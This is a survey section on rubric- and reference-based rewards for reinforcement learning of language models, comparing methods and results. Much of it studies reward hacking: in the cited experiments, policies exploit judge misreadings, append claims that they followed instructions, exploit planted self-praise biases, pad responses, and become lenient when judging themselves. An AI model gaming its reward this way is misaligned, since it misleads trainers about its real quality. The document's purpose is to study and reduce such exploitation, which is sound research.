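Huang, Lin and colleagues report a second score for General-Reasoner, but five of its seven components are identical to those of an untrained Llama model, which looks like a copying error. DARL's lead over RLPR in the first column comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, where DARL scored 23.3 and RLPR 16.3 on only 30 problems. On the other five benchmarks the two are within 0.2 points on average. DARL's lead in the second column is much larger, but Qwen's instruction-tuned model scored higher still. On writing, that model scored 80.7 and DARL 70.9, so training with a reward based on reference answers is far from the best available method for open-ended prose.

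VeriFree scores below General-Reasoner here, but Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree matched or beat training with a judge. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method scores differently in papers that use different models to grade the final answers. Differences of a point or two between these methods therefore mean little.

### Choosing a method

The trainer can start by running a matcher on a few hundred of the policy's responses and having a person inspect the ones it rejects. If nearly all the rejected responses are in fact wrong, as is common with short numerical answers, a judge would correct few errors and would add a new risk. A few more matcher rules for units and notation may be enough.

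If the matcher rejects a large share of correct responses, a hybrid of matcher and judge has the best evidence. The measured gains are mostly 2 to 4 points, and training takes 6% to 26% longer. The judge should be trained to give a direct verdict, and in mathematics its prompt should leave out the question. A stronger grader still needs to recheck samples throughout the run, because the reward in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' run looked normal for hundreds of steps before it diverged from the answers' actual correctness.

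VeriFree suits short references in a consistent style, especially if there is no memory for a judge or the available judges are easy to fool. For references of a sentence or two, RLPR's average is more practical, as long as predictable words don't dominate it. JEPO is an option when only long worked solutions are available, but someone still has to check that the policy's solutions are valid. If good responses can differ in content as well as wording, comparing them with a single reference by any method will penalise most of them, so a rubric is the better choice.

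## Scoring a response against a rubric

One medical question in a Scale AI training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The question's rubric sets the weight of each criterion in advance, so a judge doesn't have to decide how much each difference from the reference answer matters. It gives 5 points each for applying the right formula and for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial, and 2 or 3 for each of three smaller criteria. It deducts a point for giving the full amount without mentioning the danger.

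*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces rubrics back to educational assessment. Some criteria are yes-or-no statements and others get a graded mark. The trainer has to combine the marks into a single reward.

### From marks to a reward

Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and a pitfall (an error to avoid) with weight −4. A judge sets $m_j$ to 1 if the description in criterion $j$ fits the response, and to 0 if it doesn't. The normalised reward is

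$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,m_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-m_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

A response that meets the first and third criteria scores $(5+2)/14=7/14$ if it commits the pitfall and $(5+2+4)/14=11/14$ if it avoids it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, get the same result by phrasing each pitfall as something the response avoids and giving it a positive weight.

A trainer could instead subtract 4 for the pitfall and divide by 10, the sum of the positive weights, giving 0.3 and 0.7. GRPO's normalisation makes these rewards equivalent to 7/14 and 11/14, but the choice matters if the trainer sets negative totals to zero or adds other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, trains research agents on a weighted average of rubric marks and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search tools.

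A weighted sum also lets minor successes make up for a serious failure. In the example, a response that misses the most important criterion but gets everything else right earns 9/14, the same as one that meets only that criterion and avoids the pitfall. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, Huawei, 2026), which deals with questions about images, prevents this by labelling some criteria essential. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. A policy that rarely meets every essential criterion may then get many groups in which every response scores zero, and it learns nothing from those groups.

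Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use a softer ranking. Their system, ReVeR, separates hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which a judge scores from 0 to 100. If a response meets $n$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $a$, the reward is

$$S=n+\frac{a}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so no score on the principles can make up for a broken rule. A response that meets two hard rules and scores 60 and 80 on two principles earns $2+70/101\approx2.69$. One that meets a single rule and scores 100 on both principles earns about 1.99. Unlike Huawei's gate, this reward still distinguishes between responses that break at least one rule.

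### Rubrics compared with a single rating

To test whether rubrics improve training, Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

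In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall in the experiments, but explicit aggregation lets a trainer trace a low reward to the criterion that caused it.

Implicit aggregation improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, compared with a judge that gave a rating without a rubric. HealthBench contains 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the larger gain could come from learning to write responses that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it is multiple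 choice.

The researchers also trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare rubrics from different writers. All rubric rows below use implicit aggregation.

| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by o3-mini, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
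| Rubric by o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the overall rating, and giving it a rubric written without one added 8.1. A rubric written from a reference answer added 12.0. Rubrics written without reference answers can therefore still help a lot, but they add about 4 points less. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that even their weakest rubrics significantly outperform ratings based on a reference, which is hard to support with a difference of 0.3 points.

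The experiments provide little evidence that careful weighting helps. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9, so including the lesser criteria seems to matter more than weighting them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, worked worse than rubrics written for each question.

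Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. The researchers trained policies using judges of several sizes, and the policies scored between 25.0 and 27.9 with rubrics and between 22.0 and 25.4 without them. The largest improvement, 4.7 points, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts can't write criteria for tens of thousands of prompts, but marking responses against criteria is much cheaper than writing them. One training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and its 50 steps cost roughly $12 in judge fees. Each step had eight responses to each of 32 prompts, so marking a response cost about a tenth of a cent.

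*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a rubric with a small amount of expert time. The researchers, at the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train a model to rewrite questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the recurring reasons into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the question. Before training, they checked the judge's scores against expert labels they had set aside.

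The reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of how well each query retrieved the answer. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and retrieval improved by up to 6%. A noisy judge would also make rewards differ, so the improvement in retrieval is better evidence that the extra signal was useful. The experiment used a public set of general questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the four criteria would work on Vanguard's own documents.

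A model can write a separate rubric for every prompt, but the rubric may omit facts the model doesn't know. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DR-Rubric, in which the model first runs several rounds of web search to collect facts, constraints and common mistakes, then turns these into short criteria. A judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average.

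They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts per round, changing only the source of the rubrics. The table averages the trained models' scores over three benchmarks of research tasks and three of expert knowledge and reasoning. In the last two rows, the policy researched and wrote its own rubrics, and each round started from the previous round's model.

| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Knowledge and reasoning |
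|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing rubrics from benchmarks and datasets | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| DR-Rubric with GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| DR-Rubric with Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| DR-Rubric with the policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| DR-Rubric with the policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

GPT-5's rubrics were hardly better than the existing ones on research tasks. Experts hadn't written all of the existing rubrics, which included model-written ones from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The comparison also doesn't include rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching, so it doesn't show how much searching contributed.

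Self-written rubrics improved knowledge and reasoning but did much less for research tasks. They also became dangerous with repetition. When Mei and colleagues continued the process on a 30-billion-parameter model, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. Each round's rubrics came from a policy that the previous round's rubrics had already distorted. (A related approach derives criteria from the policy's own pooled answers.)

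Criteria can also come from people's preferences. Two earlier systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, learned to write criteria that explain why people preferred one response to another. Such a rubric may omit a requirement that both responses meet or both miss. ReVeR writes criteria from the instruction alone and uses preferences only to filter its training examples. It keeps an example if marking with the resulting rubric favours the response people preferred.

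Liu and Wang compared the generated rubrics with rubrics that experts wrote from the same instructions. On instruction-following prompts, 48% of ReVeR's criteria matched an expert's, compared with 32% of Rubric-ARM's. But ReVeR found only 47% of the experts' criteria, close to Rubric-RM's 44%. Such omissions can matter more than the quality of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a stronger judge doesn't prevent reward hacking when the rubric omits important ways to fail.

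Rewarding the rubric writer for predicting preferences made its rubrics less faithful to the task. After Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's writer this way, the system's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its rubrics included only 39% of the experts' criteria. The rubrics replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. Policies trained on the less faithful version performed about as well as those trained on the more faithful one, scoring 0.8 points higher with GRPO and 0.5 points lower with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

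Accuracy at predicting preferences was no more reliable a guide to training results. Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but the policy trained with it using GRPO averaged 51.8, below both the untrained policy (53.9) and the policy trained with Rubric-RM (55.1). A trainer choosing between rubric generators should therefore run a short training trial with each and grade the resulting policies with something other than the training judge. *Rubricon* (2026) compared trained policies in this way but used the same model to grade responses in training and in the test. Its automatically refined rubrics produced better policies than a rival generator's at every checkpoint, as measured by expert criteria on held-out HealthBench prompts.

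### Credit for meeting part of a request

A rubric usually rewards an incomplete response in part, which gives the policy more to learn from but also changes what training maximises. If a request has eight requirements, a response that meets seven earns 0.875 under equal weights, although the user may consider it a failure.

*Soft-SVeRL*, from Cohere, tests this trade-off on instructions that programs can check, so the true reward is known. The DeepSeek-R1 model turned each prompt into a checklist, and a judge answered yes or no to each item. The reward was the share of items met. After 500 steps of training with a 20-billion-parameter judge, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.9 to 84.2 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. It reached 85.0 with a 120-billion-parameter judge and 88.9 with the programs as the grader.

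A checklist helps partly because single requirements are easier to judge. The smaller judge's Youden's $J$ was 0.59 on individual items but only 0.14 on whole responses. Averaging also cancels some errors. If the errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.03 for eight items, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. Errors with a common cause, such as a bias towards confident prose, don't cancel.

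Training on checklists scored 3.4 points higher than training on one verdict for the whole response with the smaller judge, but 0.6 points lower with the larger one. Partial credit is therefore most useful when the judge assesses whole responses poorly. A trainer can also limit the reward for incomplete responses by giving 1 to a response that meets every item and $\beta$ times the share of items met to any other. With $\beta=0.5$, a response that meets seven of eight items would receive 0.44, so meeting the last one would more than double its reward.

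The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the judge. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the policy scored 75.1 with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4 with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 85.9 with the true list of constraints. Using the larger judge with DeepSeek-R1's checklists raised the score from 82.4 to 84.0. This test favours checklists because every instruction came with a definite set of requirements, whereas an essay's argument is harder to divide into separate items.

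### Judges that gather evidence

A judge may be unable to apply even a good criterion just by reading the responses. Liu and Wang give the example of a request for college advice that has to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both produced the right criterion, but Rubric-ARM's judge compared the responses by reading and preferred the one with 13 every time. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a short Python program and chose correctly in all six runs.

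ReVeR's judge identifies which criteria are mechanical, such as word limits, banned terms and arithmetic, and writes a program to check them. It can run up to three programs per response, so it can try to fix one that fails. It marks the other criteria by reasoning about the text. The score of a policy trained with this judge rose from 72.1% to 76.0% on the strictest IFEval measure, while the score of one trained with Rubric-ARM fell to 63.4%. Part of that fall came from reward hacking, because Rubric-ARM's policy learned to end responses by claiming that it had followed the instructions. Such a claim can mislead a judge that only reads the response, but not a program that counts its words. The two systems also differ in their rubrics and in how their judges were trained, so the programs may not account for the whole difference.

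Huawei's system leaves less to the judge's discretion. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a position in an image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. For less definite criteria, a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 after reading the response and a written reference. The judge isn't given the image, which keeps it from working out an answer itself and crediting the response with it, as Zhao and colleagues' judges seem to have done.

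Yu and colleagues compared their rubrics with ordinary RLVR on three sets of training data. The rubrics raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The gains are small, but the RLVR runs already had answers to check, so the rubrics could add only the details that a final answer leaves out.

The judge needs evidence from outside the response to score factual claims. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that have the judge check statements against a knowledge base. Searching for every claim in millions of responses could be slow, so it makes sense to do the research once per prompt, as DR-Rubric does, and search during training only for claims the rubric doesn't cover.

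### When the policy is also the judge

Using the policy as its own judge would avoid the need for a second model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a frozen copy of the initial policy was too weak a judge to help, and the IFEval score was 73.8 after training. When the judge shared the policy's parameters and was updated with it, the score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. The model began answering yes to almost every rubric item when judging, because lenient judging was easier to learn than writing better responses.

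To prevent this, the Cohere researchers also trained the model to judge labelled examples correctly, as well as recent responses on which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They penalised it for answering yes to items in responses that had failed overall. With these measures and eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0 after 100 steps without collapsing. This is well below the 82.4 reached in 200 steps with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, and the method still requires labelled examples.

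*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the same arrangement in a released model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-AI prepares training data with rubrics and has the policy itself judge the responses. This replaces the conventional reward model trained on human preferences. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answers. The company says that this makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

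Its account of the method gives no measurements to support those claims, and it doesn't explain who writes the rubrics, how their criteria are weighted, or what stops the policy from becoming lenient. Training the judge directly may prevent leniency if the human annotations serve as a fixed standard, much as the labelled examples did at Cohere. The papers from Scale AI, Huawei, Cohere and Vanguard give much more detail, but they describe research experiments, which may differ from how those companies train the models they deploy.

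## How policies exploit rubrics, and what reduces it

A bad response can earn a high rubric score because the judge misreads a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. The rubric for the acidosis question gives 5 points for recommending a first dose of about 150 mEq. If a response says only to start with a partial dose and the judge awards the points anyway, the judge has misread the criterion, and a better judge would fix that. But if another response recommends the right dose and invents a drug interaction, even a perfect judge would give it full marks when no criterion covers invented facts.

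### Criteria that the judge misreads

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. On the model's responses before this training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while the strong judge disagreed on 8% in both subjects.

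To see what training was teaching the policy, they looked only at criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

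Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using a larger policy didn't help. With the weak judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting worse, because once real progress stops, misreadings make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more common than before. HealthBench scores are clearer evidence of whether the policy is getting worse. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was 31.6% at step 450. The panel can also be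 wrong. On a separate set of expert-marked responses, its members agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe and sort 53,447 misreadings. In 36% of them, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, as when a criterion requires three symptoms and the response lists two. In 35%, the judge credited the response with something it didn't contain, as when a response says only that a drug increases bleeding and the judge infers the required advice to stop the drug before surgery. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely. For example, it might accept "pregnancy changes the blood" when the criterion requires the response to say that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass.

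The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also hardly changed during training, so the policies seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of finding new ones. The most common specific error, at 33%, was overlooking one part of a compound criterion, even though the judges already had instructions to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it. Splitting such criteria before training therefore looks more promising than repeating the instruction.

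Some judges give credit for content that is absent. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and tests for it by deleting the content a criterion requires and grading the response again. Empty assurances or generic safety advice sometimes still received credit after the deletion. A policy can learn to write such assurances. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric while leaving out the derivation or explanation the user requested. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the scores no longer distinguished between responses in those groups. Requiring the judge to quote the lines that support each mark, and then checking the quotations, exposes many of these claims.

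### What the rubric leaves out

Misreading doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the Scale AI runs. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The graders without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised the rating for completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but lowered the ratings for factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell by about a point.

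The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is fairly easy to list the facts that belong in an answer, but no one can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the avoidance criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor.

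Responses also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They made more false claims because they made more claims of every kind. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how many inclusion criteria a response met. These are correlations from one run, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

The 78.4% figure may also overstate the preference for the untrained model. The graders had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response, which favors the untrained model's style. On HealthBench prompts, the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model in only 57% of decided comparisons.

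The result also depends on the subject and the grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics in four fields, then had two models compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. In medicine, one grader preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one grader preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a trainer who used only one grader could have concluded either that training helped or that it hurt.

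Improving the judge still reduced the damage. In the Scale AI runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### The self-internalisation gap

Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions. The trainer then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without the rubric. For a prompt $x$, a rubric $C$ and a response $o$ of $|o|$ tokens, the self-internalisation gap is

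$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

Responses written with the rubric are a good standard of comparison because the policy does far better when it can see the criteria. The untrained medical model received 0.75 from the panel when it had the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it.

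In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The gap therefore shows when a policy stops learning what the rubric requires, even if the judge keeps awarding more credit. But stopping there helped only slightly. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

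The gap is measured against the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### How long a policy takes to find a bias

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. Their reward was

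$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature. The feature was the use of particular words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, or a particular layout. They recorded the two parts separately and dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.

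They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. The table's odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. The last column compares each run's final benchmark score with that of a run without the bias.

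| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good responses, probably because ordinary learning made the feature more common. Self-praise, which usually accompanied bad responses, took so much longer to spread that a 400-step trial would have missed it completely. It also did the most damage once it spread. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers associated with worse answers are the dangerous ones, though six runs are too few to establish a rule.

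The other two combinations, blessings in instruction following and layout in health, never led to exploitation. Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare there for the policy to discover in the time available. How easily the policy could produce a feature also mattered. Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and layout was the only bias that spread slowly after exploitation began. A bonus of 0.5 for a blessing is much cruder than a real judge's bias, but bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave the same relation between odds ratio and timing.

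### Removing criteria at random

Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every response with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring every response in a group on those that remain. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging compute.

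Suppose two responses each score 4 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria that contribute a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both leads shrink to 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second, so the policy gets a noisier signal from the response that depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why the method works.

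GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, first at the run's best point and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
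| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Finding that point requires a trusted grader, and Claude cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropout is therefore most useful when a trainer can't check often enough to know when to stop.

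Removing 60% of the criteria left the medical policy slightly worse than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and remove them together, which improved scores further in both subjects.

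Dropout mainly addresses misreading. With half the criteria removed, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropout can't penalise an error that the full rubric omits.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to weighted sums, which let minor successes make up for a serious failure. When a user says "My baby has a fever", the important decision is whether the child needs urgent care. A policy trained on a weighted sum answered this message with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

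The incentive was measurable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, so an answer with both changes would still score well above the original.

Their method, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task. In urgent care, these might be ruling out dangerous conditions, examining the patient and deciding where to send them. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of group $k$. The reward is

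$$r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

ProRubric groups its criteria, and a response receives a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. If a group has three criteria and the policy meets two of them half the time each, independently, improving on the third raises the expected reward by only a quarter as much as it would if the policy always met the other two. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. A language model writes the groups once, before training.

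The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each case, the kind of score that training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which assess whether the response made the right decision for the user.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
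| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter responses hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of it. Giving one overall rating, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, did as well as ProRubric in medicine and needs no new rubrics. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the methods that kept the original wording or rewrote each criterion separately recovered at most 3.2.

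The paper presents aggregation as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics were incomplete. The results support both explanations, because changing the aggregation alone recovered at most 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost, and omissions and misreadings could explain the rest. Failure clauses can also add missing criteria, and removing them lowered ProRubric's score by 2.3 points. Credit still adds up across groups, so the policy can gain by writing more. ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

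Every reinforcement learning method based on these rubrics lowered appropriateness substantially unless a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the starting model. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses released with the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3 and scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. Fine-tuning lowered scores on graduate-level science questions, but it is worth trying before building a rubric reward if good example responses are available. The medical runs in all three studies (the Scale AI experiment, the dropout experiment and this one) used rubrics from one collection, RubricHub, so some of the damage may be specific to it.

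### Checking criteria with programs

In Huawei's system, a language model extracts values from the response and a program checks them. This reduces misreading by giving the judge less to decide. Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 responses they constructed to deserve no credit. Some gave no final answer, some were irrelevant, some were wrong but plausible, and some came from a search for the judge's weaknesses.

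| Setup | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Judge can see the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Model can see the correct values | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

These are false-positive rates. Accuracy on normal responses was between 94.6% and 95.3% in every setup, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference between the setups.

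The protection is only partial. On the adversarial responses, criteria that ended in a program check gave false credit 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria that a judge marked directly. The program is exact, but a response can still mislead the language model into extracting an answer that the response never gave. Neither the program checks nor the system's gate on essential criteria helps when the rubric omits a requirement. Yu and colleagues name incomplete model-written rubrics as a limitation.

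### Rewriting the rubric

The most direct remedy for an omission in a rubric is to find and fix it before the policy exploits it. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to attack a rubric and another to repair it. The attacker writes a response that earns full marks but has a serious defect, which a separate judge must confirm. The repairer revises the criteria, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital gave full marks to a response that named Paris but placed it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checked the city's location. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

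On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 settings. This result matters more because, as the comparison of rubric generators showed, accuracy on paired responses has been a poor guide to training results. The method still depends on the attacker coming up with the same defects that training will later produce.

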